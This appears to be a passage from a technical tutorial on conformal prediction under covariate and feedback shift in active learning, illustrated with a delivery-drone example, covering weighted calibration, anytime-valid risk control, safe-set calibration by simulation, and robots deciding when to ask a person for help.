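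An acquisition function that favours uncertain predictions changes the mix of flights. If it sends the drone to B on 80 per cent of flights, a threshold of 1 metre covers only the other 20 per cent. The wind is the same and the model is no worse, but most flights now go where the model's errors are large. A planner that used the threshold as its safety margin would leave too little room on 80 per cent of flights.

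### Weighting the calibration scores

Tibshirani, Barber, Candès and Ramdas (2019) found a repair, which is to count each calibration score according to how much more often its kind of input will now occur. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (2025) sets out the rule. Each input x has a weight:

w(x) = (probability of x under the new selection rule) / (probability of x in the calibration data)

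For a new input x, calibration score i then receives the share

p(i) = w(x(i)) / (w(x(1)) + … + w(x(n)) + w(x))

The new case gets the remaining share, w(x) divided by the same total. Its score is still unknown, so the rule treats it as infinite. The threshold is the score at which the shares, added up from the lowest score, first reach 1−α. If every weight is 1, each share is 1/(n+1) and the rule is ordinary split conformal prediction.

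In the example, the weight is 0.8/0.1 = 8 for flights in B and 0.2/0.9 = 0.22 for flights in A. Suppose there are 100 calibration flights, 90 from A and 10 from B, and the errors in B were 1.2, 1.4 and so on up to 3.0 metres. The unweighted rule uses the 91st smallest score, 1.2 metres. Under the weighted rule, a new flight in B brings the total weight to 108. The A scores together make up 18.5 per cent of it, and each B score makes up 7.4 per cent, as does the new flight's infinite score. All ten B scores are needed to reach 90 per cent, so the threshold is 3.0 metres.

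For a new flight in A, the total is only 100.2 and nine B scores are enough. This gives 2.8 metres, far more than open country needs. The guarantee still holds only on average, now over the new mix of flights, and the rule uses the same raw errors for both regions. Dividing each error by the model's standard deviation, as described earlier, would let the intervals differ more between regions.

### Fewer effective data and infinite intervals

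The weighted threshold depends almost entirely on the ten flights in B. A common measure of the resulting loss of precision is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 100²/(10 × 8² + 90 × 0.22²), so the 100 flights are about as informative as 15.5 equally weighted ones.

*Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives one reason to use effective sample size. For given weights, the variance of a weighted average of values between −1 and 1 is at most one divided by the effective sample size. In the example, this bound rises from 0.01 to 0.064. Effective sample size is only a guide, however, because the error bounds in *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) also depend on the largest weight and other constants. That paper explicitly does not claim that effective sample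 size alone determines the error.

More data from the old mix of cases can make an unweighted method fail more often. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) simulates a classification task in which the test cases are harder than the calibration cases, and compares a weighted method with two unweighted ones. The weighted method certifies a threshold only if the risk is within the limit with at least 95 per cent credibility. With ten calibration cases, an effective sample size of about seven, it certified no threshold in 93 per cent of trials. One unweighted method always certified a threshold and exceeded the limit in 28 per cent of trials, while the other was conservative enough in small samples to offset the shift. With 100 cases it was no longer conservative enough, and both unweighted methods exceeded the limit in nearly every trial. The weighted method then certified a threshold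 every time and exceeded the limit in just under 8 per cent of trials, still more than the 5 per cent that its credibility level suggests.

If the new case's share of the total weight is larger than α, the weights on the finite scores add up to less than 1−α and the interval is infinite. The calibration weights average about 1, so their sum is about n, and the interval is finite only if w(x) is at most about nα/(1−α). With 100 calibration flights and α = 0.1, this limit is about 11. If only five of the 100 flights had been in B, the weight for B would be 0.8/0.05 = 16. A new flight there would then have 16/116, or 14 per cent, of the total weight, and its interval would be infinite.

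The method is right to give no finite bound here, as it is when the calibration set is too small. But this happens in the regions an active learner prioritizes, where data are scarce, so a planner that needs a finite margin cannot enter them.

A drone can keep its intervals finite by raising its share of city flights gradually and calibrating on the flights it makes along the way. If 30 of the 100 calibration flights had been in B, for example, the weights would be 2.7 and 0.29, and the effective sample size would be 46. However, the learner chose those flights by looking at earlier ones, and the weights above assume that nobody used the calibration data to set the new mix.

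### Feedback covariate shift

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, named this situation feedback covariate shift. A learner trains on independent draws from one distribution, and the trained model then determines the distribution of the next input. Their main example is an engineer who fits a model to measured proteins and then picks a new protein that the model predicts will glow more brightly. Another is a self-driving car, whose vision model influences which situations the car enters next.

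The dependence matters because chance variation in the data affects both which protein is chosen and the model's error on it. If measurement noise made some proteins look brighter than they are, the model overestimates the brightness of similar proteins and is more likely to choose one of them. Its error therefore tends to be larger on the chosen protein than on one picked without looking at the data.

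To correct for this, Fannjiang and colleagues weight each past flight i. They replace it with the new flight in the training data, retrain the learner, and compute the probability that the retrained learner would choose flight i. They divide this by flight i's original probability to get its weight. Because the new flight's outcome is unknown, they repeat the calculation for every candidate outcome and keep the outcomes whose scores fall within the weighted threshold. They prove that the resulting sets have coverage of at least 1−α at any sample size.

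The swap takes a lot of computing time when models are slow to train. With 32 past cases and 100 candidate outcomes, one prediction set requires training 33 × 100 = 3,300 models. Split conformal prediction can avoid this in the first round. If the learner chooses the next flight using only a separate training set, the calibration flights do not influence the choice, and the ordinary weights are correct.

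### From one round to many

In active learning, each chosen flight joins the data and influences the next choice, over many rounds. Stanton, Maddox and Wilson (2023) met this problem when they added conformal prediction to Bayesian optimisation, which uses a model's predictions and uncertainty to search for the input with the best outcome. Their method kept the search in regions where the conformal sets would have a bounded width. In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) recall that the 2023 team had noted a gap in the theory, which left the method without a formal coverage guarantee after the first round.

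Repeating the one-step argument does not fill the gap, because its proof requires each selection probability to depend on all the other data, but not on their order. This requirement fails over two rounds because the first chosen flight depends on the flights before it but not on the one after it.

Prinster and colleagues returned to the ranking argument behind conformal prediction. Suppose someone puts the n past cases and the new one in a bag, so that their values are known but their order is not. The probability that the new case was z(i) is

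P(new case = z(i) | bag) = Σ f(orders with z(i) last) / Σ f(all orders)

where f is the joint probability density of the cases in a given order. If all orders are equally probable, the ratio is n!/(n+1)! = 1/(n+1), the share used in split conformal prediction. Otherwise, these probabilities take the place of the shares in the weighted rule. The resulting sets contain the truth with a probability of at least 1−α for any joint distribution that has a density.

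The theorem is harder to use than the paper's title suggests, because it requires knowing the density f, which in general nobody does. It is easier to use in the case that Prinster and colleagues call multistep feedback covariate shift, where the first n inputs are independent draws from one distribution, the learner chooses each later input using everything before it, and the relation between input and outcome never changes. The density f is then a product of selection probabilities and outcome probabilities. The outcome probabilities are the same in every order of the data, so they cancel and leave only the selection probabilities, which the learner can record.

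Suppose a drone flies in one of two regions, A or B, on each flight. Its first flight is in A with probability 0.9. Each later flight goes to the less visited region with probability 0.8, or to either region with equal probability if they are tied. The bag holds three flights, two in A and one in B.

| Order of flights | Probability of these choices |
|---|---|
| A, A, B | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.144 |
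| A, B, A | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.360 |
| B, A, A | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.040 |

The probability that the flight in B came last is 0.144/0.544 = 0.26. For each of the two flights in A, it is 0.37. If the flights were exchangeable, each would have had a probability of 1/3.

Listing the orders soon becomes impossible, since 20 past flights and a new one can be arranged in 21! orders, about 5 × 10¹⁹. The calculation is smaller if the first n cases are independent draws and the learner ignores the order of its training data, but after t rounds it still has (n+1)(n+2)…(n+t) terms. With n = 16, that is 2.4 million terms after five rounds and about 10¹¹⁷ after 70.

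Prinster and colleagues therefore keep only the selection probabilities of the d most recent rounds in each product. With d = 1, each past case is weighted by how likely the latest learner would be to choose it. With d = 3, the 70th round needs about 614,000 terms. In their timing test, which started with 16 calibration cases, computing the weights took 1.6 milliseconds for d = 3, 0.7 seconds for d = 5 and 14 seconds for d = 6. The theorem guarantees coverage only for the exact weights, so whether a small d is good enough has to be tested experimentally.

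### Tests on proteins and on active learning

The 2024 paper first tested the method on protein design. The data contain the measured blue and red brightness of a fluorescent protein under all 8,192 combinations of 13 changes, each either present or absent. The learner started with 32 proteins picked at random, fitted a linear model, and chose each further protein with a probability that rose exponentially with its predicted brightness. The target coverage was 90 per cent, and the researchers repeated the experiment 1,000 times.

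With d = 2, the new intervals kept coverage at or above the target in all five rounds for both colours. Coverage fell below the target with both ordinary conformal prediction and the one-step method of Fannjiang and colleagues. The new intervals were wider than the one-step intervals in rounds two to four, where the one-step method lost coverage, and about as wide in rounds one and five, where it kept coverage.

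The second test used a neural network instead of the linear model, with 32 proteins for training and 32 for calibration, and ran for ten rounds. Depths of 3 and 4 kept coverage at the target throughout and gave nearly the same results, which suggests that distant rounds matter little in this task. The median interval was only slightly wider than the one-step interval in later rounds. However, both methods sometimes returned infinite intervals, which Prinster and colleagues acknowledge could be unacceptable in some applications.

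The active-learning test used four public datasets, on aircraft noise, crime, medical spending and blog comments. A Gaussian process started with 64 training cases and 16 calibration cases and chose 70 more, favouring those with the largest predictive variance. With d = 3, coverage stayed at the 90 per cent target on all four datasets over 350 repetitions, and the intervals narrowed as data accumulated. Coverage fell below the target with unweighted split conformal prediction, the one-step method and the adaptive method of Gibbs and Candès.

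At the step size used in this test, the adaptive method's long-run bound guarantees nothing after only 70 rounds, so the method's failure does not contradict its proof. Larger steps tended to make coverage worse on the aircraft-noise data, possibly because the calibration set kept changing and the corrections went out of date. A weighted method can adjust for the change in inputs before the first miss, because that change is known in advance.

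Infinite intervals arise easily with so few calibration cases. With 16 cases and α = 0.1, an interval is infinite whenever the new case's weight is more than 1.8 times the average weight of the calibration cases. To prevent this, Prinster and colleagues changed the learner instead of the intervals. They capped the selection probabilities so that, under the one-step weights, no candidate's share of the total weight could reach α. This removed every infinite interval over the 70 rounds without loss of coverage. The model's error sometimes fell more slowly at first but ended at a similar level on most datasets. The cap loosened as calibration data accumulated.

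The test conditions favoured the method. The researchers computed the selection probabilities exactly and drew all outcomes from fixed datasets with added noise, so two of the theorem's main assumptions held by construction. The tests also had no safety constraint, since no harm results when a protein's value falls outside its interval. They show that weighting can keep intervals valid while a learner collects data, but they did not measure whether the data collection was safe.

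### Faster ways to compute the weights

Instead of summing over all orders, a program can sample some of them. In *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data*, Nair and Janson (2023) sample with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves at random from one order to another and visits more probable orders more often. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster and colleagues use a simpler shortcut, treating all past policies as a single mixture and dividing the new policy's probability by the mixture's, so computing time grows only in proportion to the number of cases. Their guarantee, too, is for the exact weights.

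Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, point out that no theory relates the mixture weights to the exact ones, and propose a third approximation. They build a table with one row for each round's policy and one column for each case, where each entry is the probability that the policy would have chosen the case. They then apply the Sinkhorn algorithm, which rescales the rows and columns in turn until each row and column sums to 1. The last row gives the weights. Like the exact formula, the table assigns every case to exactly one round, but it requires far less computation than summing over all orders.

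The method may be poor for very small samples and good for larger ones. Suppose the old rule (90 per cent A) chose the first flight, the new rule (80 per cent B) chose the second, and the bag holds one flight in A and one in B. The exact probability that the flight in B came second is 0.72/0.74 = 0.97, but the rescaled table gives 0.86. With the 100 calibration flights from the earlier example and a new flight in B, the table gives each flight in B 7.3 per cent, close to the exact 7.4. Guo and colleagues also report small approximation errors in their experiments.

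They also compared it with the 2024 approximation on a breast cancer diagnosis task, where the policy had to keep the rate of missed cancers below 4 per cent. Their weights gave a consistently lower risk, and the older method moved towards the same result as it included more rounds. This convergence suggests that the new weights are closer to the exact ones, whereas a lower risk alone could just reflect more caution. The table still simplifies by treating each past policy as fixed, without recomputing what the learner would have chosen had the cases arrived in another order.

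### What must hold for the weights to be right

Weighting requires known selection probabilities, which rules out the simplest kind of active learning. A learner that always takes the candidate with the largest variance would almost never have chosen the past cases, so the new case receives nearly all the weight and the interval is infinite. Selection in the 2024 experiments was therefore random, with a probability proportional to exp(λ × variance), where λ here sets how strongly selection favors uncertain inputs. The two parcels in the Gaussian process example have variances of 0.35 and 0.99. At λ = 10, the value used in the active-learning test, the drone would choose the heavier parcel about 600 times as often as the lighter one, and at λ = 1 about twice as often. A smaller λ keeps the weights moderate but yields less informative data.

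When a system selects its own data, the selection probabilities are known, but this is an advantage only if the record is accurate. If a pilot vetoes some of the planned city flights, or the drone loses recordings from rough flights more often than from smooth ones, the true selection probabilities differ from those in the software. The weights also correct only for the learner's choices, not for a change of season, unless someone includes the weather in the probabilities.

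When nobody knows the probabilities, engineers can estimate the weights from samples of old and new inputs. The original result assumes known weights, and *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) credits Lei and Candès (2021) with extending it to approximate ones. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) computes how estimating the weights affects the variance of the true miss rate in a simple model with 2,000 calibration cases. On the paper's scale, the variance is 0.736 with known weights and slightly lower, 0.718, with weights estimated from 8,000 new inputs. It rises to 0.812 with 500 new inputs and to 1.113 with 125, which is about 50% higher than with known weights. A learner that has just begun to explore a region has similarly few new inputs to estimate from. These figures assume that the engineers chose the right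 form for the weights.

Old and new inputs must overlap as well. *KMM-CP* (2026) states that every kind of input that can occur under the new rule must have been possible in the calibration data. If a drone has only carried parcels of up to two kilograms, there is no score to reweight for a four-kilogram parcel. The permutation formula then gives the new case all the weight, and the resulting interval is infinite, which makes it valid but useless. Estimated weights are more dangerous, because an estimator may assign an ordinary weight to an input unlike anything in the calibration data and produce a finite interval that the data do not support.

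Finally, there must be no concept shift. If worn propellers make every flight in B less accurate, the old scores from B are too small, and no weighting can correct this.

### Why the sets cannot be used to choose the policy

If an operator has valid prediction sets for several policies and flies the one with the narrowest intervals, the coverage guarantee no longer holds for the chosen policy. Suppose ten routes have the same distribution of forecast errors, and the operator calibrates each on its own 19 flights with α = 0.1. For any route fixed in advance, the interval contains the truth 90 per cent of the time on average. But if the operator picks the route with the smallest threshold, average coverage on that route is only about 78 per cent, because picking this way selects for calibration errors that happened to be low. Relaxing α after seeing the calibration results introduces the same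 bias.

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster and colleagues distinguish a "descriptive" use of conformal prediction, which measures uncertainty under a given policy, from a "prescriptive" use, which selects the policy. They argue that the earlier weighted methods support only the descriptive use, because selection makes the new policy depend on the calibration data in a way that the weights don't account for. This limits Fannjiang and colleagues' suggestion to use their prediction sets to compare settings of a design algorithm. The sets are informative for this comparison, but the stated coverage no longer holds for the setting chosen.

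An active learner also uses past data to choose its next input, but weighting handles that case because the learner follows a known rule. A program can therefore compute what the learner would have chosen if the data had come in another order. The 2024 theorem would in principle also cover an operator who followed a known rule for comparing intervals, but the calculation becomes circular because the intervals depend on the weights, the weights depend on the policy, and the policy depends on the intervals. Stanton, Maddox and Wilson encountered this circularity in their optimisation method.

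The operator can avoid the problem by choosing a policy first and then calibrating it on data that played no part in the choice. In the example, 19 new flights on the chosen route would restore 90 per cent coverage. This requires a second set of flights, and if the policy is new and possibly dangerous, the operator has to make them before knowing its risk. Alternatively, the operator can start with data collected under a safe policy and account for the choice of policy in the calibration.

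## Choosing which recorded inputs to label or keep

Suppose a fleet of drones returns with 10,000 new images of obstacles, and the operator can pay people to label about 1,000 of them. The danger is that a planner will later rely on a model whose stated error rate is wrong, since labelling recorded images cannot itself cause a collision. The same problem arises when a drone has to decide in flight which recordings to keep, and when each label requires a long simulation.

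### Conformal acquisition rules

Conformal prediction can rank the images through p-values. Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, define the p-value of a candidate label as

p-value = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the label's score) / (n + 1)

A low p-value means that few calibration images fitted their true labels as badly as this image fits the candidate label. The labels with p-values above α form the prediction set, the same set that the threshold q gives. An operator can label the images with the largest prediction sets, where several labels remain plausible, or those with the lowest credibility, where no label fits well. An image's credibility is its largest p-value. In 2012, *Active Learning Using Conformal Predictors* (Makili, Vega Sánchez and Dormido-Canto) already used conformal predictors to look for a small but sufficient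 training set for image classification.

Suppose a classifier distinguishes trees, poles and power lines, and the score is 1 minus the predicted probability of the label. The two largest of 19 calibration scores are 0.55 and 0.80. With α = 0.1, the threshold is the second largest score, 0.55, so the prediction set contains every label with a predicted probability of at least 0.45.

| Image | Probabilities (tree, pole, power line) | p-values | Prediction set |
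|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49, 0.47, 0.04 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.05 | tree, pole |
| B | 0.40, 0.32, 0.28 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | empty |
| C | 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 | tree |

The largest-set rule picks A and the credibility rule picks B. Ranking by set size alone would put B last, below the obvious tree in C, even though the classifier can barely identify what B shows.

Plain uncertainty sampling makes the same two choices. Picking the image with the lowest top probability gives B, and picking the one with the smallest gap between its top two probabilities gives A. With this score, a label's p-value depends only on its predicted probability, so credibility ranks images just as the top probability does, but with more ties. In regression, if the score is the absolute error, every interval has the same width, so the widths can't rank inputs. If the error is divided by the model's standard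 deviation, the widths rank inputs exactly as the standard deviations do.

The rankings differ when the score contains information that the predicted probabilities lack. Suppose the score is an image's distance from the nearest training images of each class. A classifier shown a construction crane must divide its probability among tree, pole and power line, and may give 0.96 to pole. But the crane is far from the training images of all three classes, so all its p-values are low and the credibility rule selects it. Conformal calibration can also put two models' outputs on a common scale. *Conformal Cross Modal Active Learning* (2026) uses it so that a vision-language model can help choose images, because such a model's outputs are often badly calibrated and not directly comparable with a classifier's probabilities.

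Comparisons so far provide little evidence about the effect of the conformal step itself. *CalPro* (2026), which presents a method for producing prediction intervals for proteins, simulated active selection in a search for protein variants with high fitness. The method found variants in the top 5 per cent with 40 per cent fewer queries than random selection and 25 per cent fewer than selection by the variance of an ensemble of models. But it also models uncertainty differently from the ensemble, and that alone could explain the gain. Chau and colleagues tested p-value summaries on two related tasks, deciding when to withhold a prediction and detecting shifted inputs. The summaries often ranked inputs better than set size did, but whether they beat summaries of the predicted probabilities depended on the task and the score.

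Set sizes and p-values also reflect noise, so these rules can keep selecting images that are merely blurred. The thousand most uncertain images may also be nearly identical frames from one flight. *Inductive conformal predictor for convolutional neural networks* therefore selects images by how informative they are, how much they differ from one another, and how many similar images lie close to them.

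### Why the chosen labels cannot set the threshold

An operator who has paid for 1,000 labels chosen by active learning can't reliably reuse them for calibration. If the model has trained on them, its errors on them are smaller than on new images, so the threshold comes out too low. Even if they are kept out of training, they are unrepresentative because the acquisition function selected them for being unusual.

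Suppose a wind model gives a standard deviation of 0.2 metres in open country, where its errors are about 0.4 metres, and 1 metre between buildings, where they are about 0.8 metres. Dividing the errors by the standard deviation gives scaled errors of about 2 in open country and 0.8 between buildings. A learner that labels the recordings with the largest standard deviation labels only flights between buildings, so it sets the threshold q near 0.8. In open country this gives an interval of plus or minus 0.16 metres, which is too narrow for nearly every forecast. With unscaled errors, the same labels would make the threshold too high for open country and leave the planner less room to manoeuvre. Choosing hard cases therefore doesn't guarantee cautious calibration, and it didn't produce it in the active-learning test by Prinster and colleagues.

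Less obvious kinds of selection can also break exchangeability. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction* (2025) studies systems that issue intervals only for selected cases and also select their calibration cases. Its strictest rule keeps a calibration case only if it would have led to the same past selection decisions as the new case. This rule preserves exchangeability but can leave so few calibration cases that the intervals become very wide. A looser rule keeps more cases but violates exchangeability in a way that is easy to miss.

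### A separate random sample

The simplest remedy is to reserve part of the budget for a random sample and use it only to set the threshold, as *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) specifies for calibration data. For example, the operator might actively select 800 images for training and draw another 200 at random for calibration.

Most of the random labels go to easy images that would teach the model little, but using fewer labels makes the calibration less precise. With a 90 per cent target, 200 random labels usually give a true coverage between 86 and 94 per cent, a range about twice as wide as with 1,000. The operator can reuse the sample for each retrained model, as long as nobody uses it to choose the images, choose the model or decide when to stop.

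### Known labelling probabilities

The operator can also use one set of labels for both purposes by selecting images at random with known, unequal probabilities. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 images look hard, and the operator labels each of these with probability 0.5 and each of the 9,000 easy ones with probability 0.05. This gives about 500 hard and 450 easy labels. If a model that has not trained on these labels misses 100 of the labelled hard images and 9 of the labelled easy ones, its raw miss rate is 109/950, or 11.5 per cent. To correct for the selection, the operator divides each miss by its labelling probability, so a hard miss counts as 2 and an easy one as 20. The total is 380 misses in 10,000 images, or 3.8 per cent.

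This is the weighting from the previous section, but here the labelling rule causes the shift. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) applies it to records of past decisions, where the outcome is known only for the action taken. The weighting makes the estimate more sensitive to rare labels. Three more misses among the easy images would raise the estimated miss rate by 0.6 percentage points.

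The probabilities must lie strictly between 0 and 1 for this to work reliably. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) gives an example in which they don't. Its method assigns cases to training or calibration with a probability that depends on how common their label is. Suppose the rule always sends a label seen once to training and a label seen twice to calibration, and the new case is swapped with one of two calibration cases that share a different label. The other calibration case is then the only one with its label, so the rule would have sent it to training. The observed split, which has it in calibration, therefore has a probability of zero, and the swapped calibration case's score gets no weight.

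A drone that discards recordings in flight should keep every kind of recording with some positive probability and store that probability with the file.

### Betting on each threshold while labels arrive

An operator who calibrates as labels come in will want to check the results and stop once the threshold seems good enough. An ordinary guarantee doesn't hold in this case, because each check is another chance to stop on results that look good by luck. Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro (2024), in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets*, developed a method that chooses which inputs to label and whose guarantee holds no matter when the operator stops.

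Their prediction sets have a setting β between 0 and 1. In image classification, a set takes the most probable classes until their probabilities add up to β. A larger β gives larger sets and fewer misses, and the method assumes that β = 1 never misses. The aim is to find the smallest β with a risk of at most α, while keeping the probability of ever using an unsafe β below some small δ. (The paper writes θ for this α, and α for this δ.)

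For every β, the method bets against the claim that the risk is α or more. Each bet starts with a wealth of 1, and every labelled case multiplies it by

1 + b(α − r)

where r is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and b is a stake chosen before the label arrives. With α = 0.1 and b = 0.5, a hit multiplies the wealth by 1.05 and a miss by 0.55. If the true risk is 10 per cent, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the risk is higher, the bet loses money on average.

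Wealth in a fair or losing game has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ (Ville's inequality). The method therefore accepts a setting as safe once its wealth reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 0.05. At these stakes, that takes 62 hits in a row, or about 84 cases if the miss rate is 2 per cent. The method starts at β = 1 and lowers β as long as the new setting and every larger one have reached this target.

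Testing many settings does not increase the chance of a false acceptance here, as it normally would, because only one of the bets can cause one. The method can reach an unsafe β only by first accepting the setting where the risk equals α, and the chance that this ever happens is at most δ. The guarantee therefore holds at all times simultaneously, so the operator can stop at any time for any reason.

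To save labels, the system computes a probability π(x) for each input x, never below a fixed minimum, and requests the label with that probability. If it obtains the label, it counts the loss r as r/π(x), and otherwise it counts the loss as zero. The average loss stays the same, so a fair bet remains fair. The stakes must be smaller, however, because a miss labelled with probability 0.25 counts as 4 and could otherwise make the wealth negative.

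Labelling a random subset of inputs does not reduce the number of labels needed. With the largest permitted stakes and no misses, a system that labels every input needs 29 labels to reach a wealth of 20, while one that labels a random quarter needs 119 inputs and about 30 labels. To save labels, the system has to vary π(x), the probability of labelling input x. Xu and colleagues show that, for a given label budget, the best π(x) is approximately proportional to the standard deviation of the loss at x. Suppose the model has a 50 per cent chance of missing on a tenth of the images and a 1 per cent chance on the rest, and the operator can label a quarter of them. Under this rule, the operator labels about 90 per cent of the doubtful images and 18 per cent of the others, which cuts the variance due to the labels by more than 40 per cent compared with labelling a random quarter.

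A rule meant to improve the model would choose different inputs. An image that the model is certain to miss has no variance in its loss, so labelling it adds nothing to the risk estimate, though the label may be very useful for training. The method also uses the model's forecast of the loss and corrects it with the labels. A poor forecast makes the wealth grow more slowly, but the guarantee still holds.

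Xu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated classification task and on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a budget of 30 per cent of inputs. They compared two active policies with labelling everything and with labelling a random 30 per cent. For the same number of labels, both active policies reached lower β, and so smaller sets, throughout the simulation, and also did better on ImageNet. All the methods kept the rate of safety violations below 5 per cent. The paper plots the advantage but does not state how many labels the active policies save.

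Xu and colleagues list two main limitations. The inputs must be independent draws from one distribution, and the analysis of the best policy requires a minimum labelling probability. The wealth also applies to only one fixed model, so an operator who retrains on the new labels has to restart the bets, using labels the new model has not trained on.

### A formula in place of the bets

*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) gives the same kind of guarantee using a formula. The method uses the smallest threshold at which the observed risk is at most α − γ(n), where γ(n) is a safety margin that shrinks as the number of labels n grows. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives no useful sets for the first 65 labels. The threshold must keep the observed miss rate to at most 6.5 per cent at 1,000 labels and 8.8 per cent at 10,000.

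An operator who commits in advance to checking only once, at 1,000 labels, can use a smaller margin from earlier work and accept an observed miss rate of 7.2 per cent. Being able to check at any time lowers the acceptable rate by about 0.8 percentage points here. Hultberg and colleagues prove that part of this reduction is unavoidable, because any margin of this form that shrinks faster than √(log log n / n) will almost surely fail at some point.

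Their method also handles a known shift between calibration and deployment, which Xu and colleagues left for future work. But it assumes that the calibration cases are independent draws, so an operator whose labelling rule adapts to earlier labels still needs the betting method.

### Choosing which simulations to run

Sometimes a label is the result of a test run. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (Deglurkar, Smith and colleagues, 2026) studies a drone that must overtake another and reach a gate without breaking constraints, such as keeping its distance. The reach-avoid set is the set of starting states (positions and velocities) from which the drone's policy succeeds. A learned model estimates this set but may classify an unsafe state as safe. The researchers label a state by simulating the drone from it for 30 steps.

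The method adapts Pick-to-Learn, which Paccagnan and others published in 2023. Pick-to-Learn starts with a pool of labelled random cases. It finds the case on which the current model does worst, adds it to the training set, retrains, and repeats until the model does well enough on every remaining case. If 40 training cases out of 4,000 are enough, the model does well enough on the other 3,960 without having trained on them. One more random case would then be unlikely to change which cases the algorithm picks, which gives a bound on the model's error on new cases.

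In active learning the pool has no labels, so the algorithm doesn't know where the model does worst. Deglurkar and colleagues replace the true error with an estimate:

estimated error(x) = a(x) + q × μ(x)

Here a(x) is a guess that is highest near the boundary of the estimated set, μ(x) is a rough scale for how wrong the guess may be, and q is a conformal threshold computed from a separate random set of labelled states. The algorithm simulates the state with the largest estimated error, retrains, and recomputes q. It repeats these steps until every estimated error in the pool is below 0.3.

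The guarantee holds even if the chosen states are not exchangeable. If the final model misjudges a new random state, the estimated error there was either low or high. The conformal step limits how often the estimate is low. If the estimate was high, the algorithm would have picked that state had it been in the pool, and the Pick-to-Learn bound limits how often this happens. With about 90 per cent confidence, the probability of misjudging a state is at most the sum of these two limits. In the two-dimensional tests, the sum was about 0.099, including 0.08 from the conformal step.

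The proof assumes that the random set is independent of the model, but the algorithm uses the same set in every round. Deglurkar and colleagues acknowledge the dependence and call it quite weak, because the model trains only on states from the pool. But the algorithm usually stops once the model makes no more errors on the random set, which favours models that happen to do well on those states. Drawing a fresh random set after the last round would remove this dependence but require about 100 more simulations.

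The tests varied two, three or four of the twelve numbers that describe the two drones. A successful two-dimensional run used at most 222 simulations: 40 to fit the first model, 112 for the random set and up to 70 chosen by the algorithm. The researchers compared the method with two earlier ones that can only raise or lower the cut-off on the learned model. The new method needed fewer simulations than every version of the earlier ones except the one tuned to use the fewest, and that version wrongly rejected more safe states. The new method also balanced the two kinds of error better. But the comparison left out runs that needed more than 70 rounds, which favors the new method.

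In two dimensions, the earlier methods mostly gave tighter bounds, as low as 0.003 with the most simulations. However, those bounds limit only the share of unsafe states in the set, while the new bound also covers safe states left out of it. In four dimensions, the new bound was 0.212, which is too weak to certify a drone because it would allow the model to misclassify about one state in five.

Choosing states near the boundary made the final set more accurate than choosing them at random, but took about the same number of simulations. The stopping rule probably explains why the number did not fall. Some state always lies near the boundary, so the researchers shrink a(x) by 5 per cent each round to make the algorithm stop. When the model makes no errors on the random set, the estimated error is twice a(x), and the error takes about 37 rounds to shrink from 2 to 0.3 whichever states the algorithm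 picks.

Deglurkar and colleagues plan to test the method on hardware. A real drone may crash if it starts from a state near the boundary of its safe set, so choosing test runs would carry a risk that it doesn't carry in simulation.

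## Deciding when to ask a person instead of acting

A drone that asks its operator before landing at an unfamiliar site avoids a doubtful action and gains a label, but these two uses call for different queries. The drone can avoid doubtful actions by asking where its model is least certain. To estimate how often its predictions are wrong, it also needs answers where the model is confident, because an error there leads directly to a wrong action.

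### Robots that ask when several actions remain possible

KnowNo, a method that Ren and others published in 2023, uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. A language model assigns probabilities to a list of possible plans, and the plans whose probabilities meet a conformal threshold form the prediction set. The robot carries out the plan if the set contains only one, and asks a person to choose if it contains more.

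Suppose a customer tells a drone to leave a parcel "by the door" of a house with two doors. The score is 1 minus the model's probability and the threshold is 0.7, so the prediction set contains every option with a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives 0.55 to the front door, 0.40 to the back door and 0.05 to the garage, the set contains both doors and the drone asks which one to use. If the customer had written "front door" and the model gave that option 0.95, the set would contain only the front door and the drone would deliver the parcel without asking.

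If each step of a five-step task had its own 90 per cent guarantee, the chance that all five prediction sets contained the correct action could be as low as 50 per cent. KnowNo therefore treats a whole task as one calibration case and scores it by its worst step, so that the 90 per cent guarantee applies to the whole task. If the person answers correctly and the robot can carry out the actions it chooses, at least 90 per cent of tasks should succeed.

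*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) calls it unrealistic to assume that a robot can carry out every instruction it understands. The guarantee also requires new tasks to resemble the calibration tasks. A person's answers let the robot complete the current task, but they do not correct an outdated threshold.

### Updating the threshold from occasional answers

The online update described earlier needs feedback after every step, which a robot that gets only occasional answers does not have. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, adapt the update to this case and call the result intermittent quantile tracking. When a label arrives, the new threshold is

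q(t+1) = q(t) + (η/p(t)) × (err(t) − α)

where p(t) is the probability that a label would arrive at step t. When no label arrives, the threshold stays the same.

In the wind example, with η = 0.5 metres and α = 0.1, a miss raised the threshold by 0.45 metres and a hit lowered it by 0.05 metres. If the drone sees only one label in five (p = 0.2), these steps become 2.25 and 0.25 metres. The steps are five times as large but happen a fifth as often, so the average movement is the same as if the drone saw every label.

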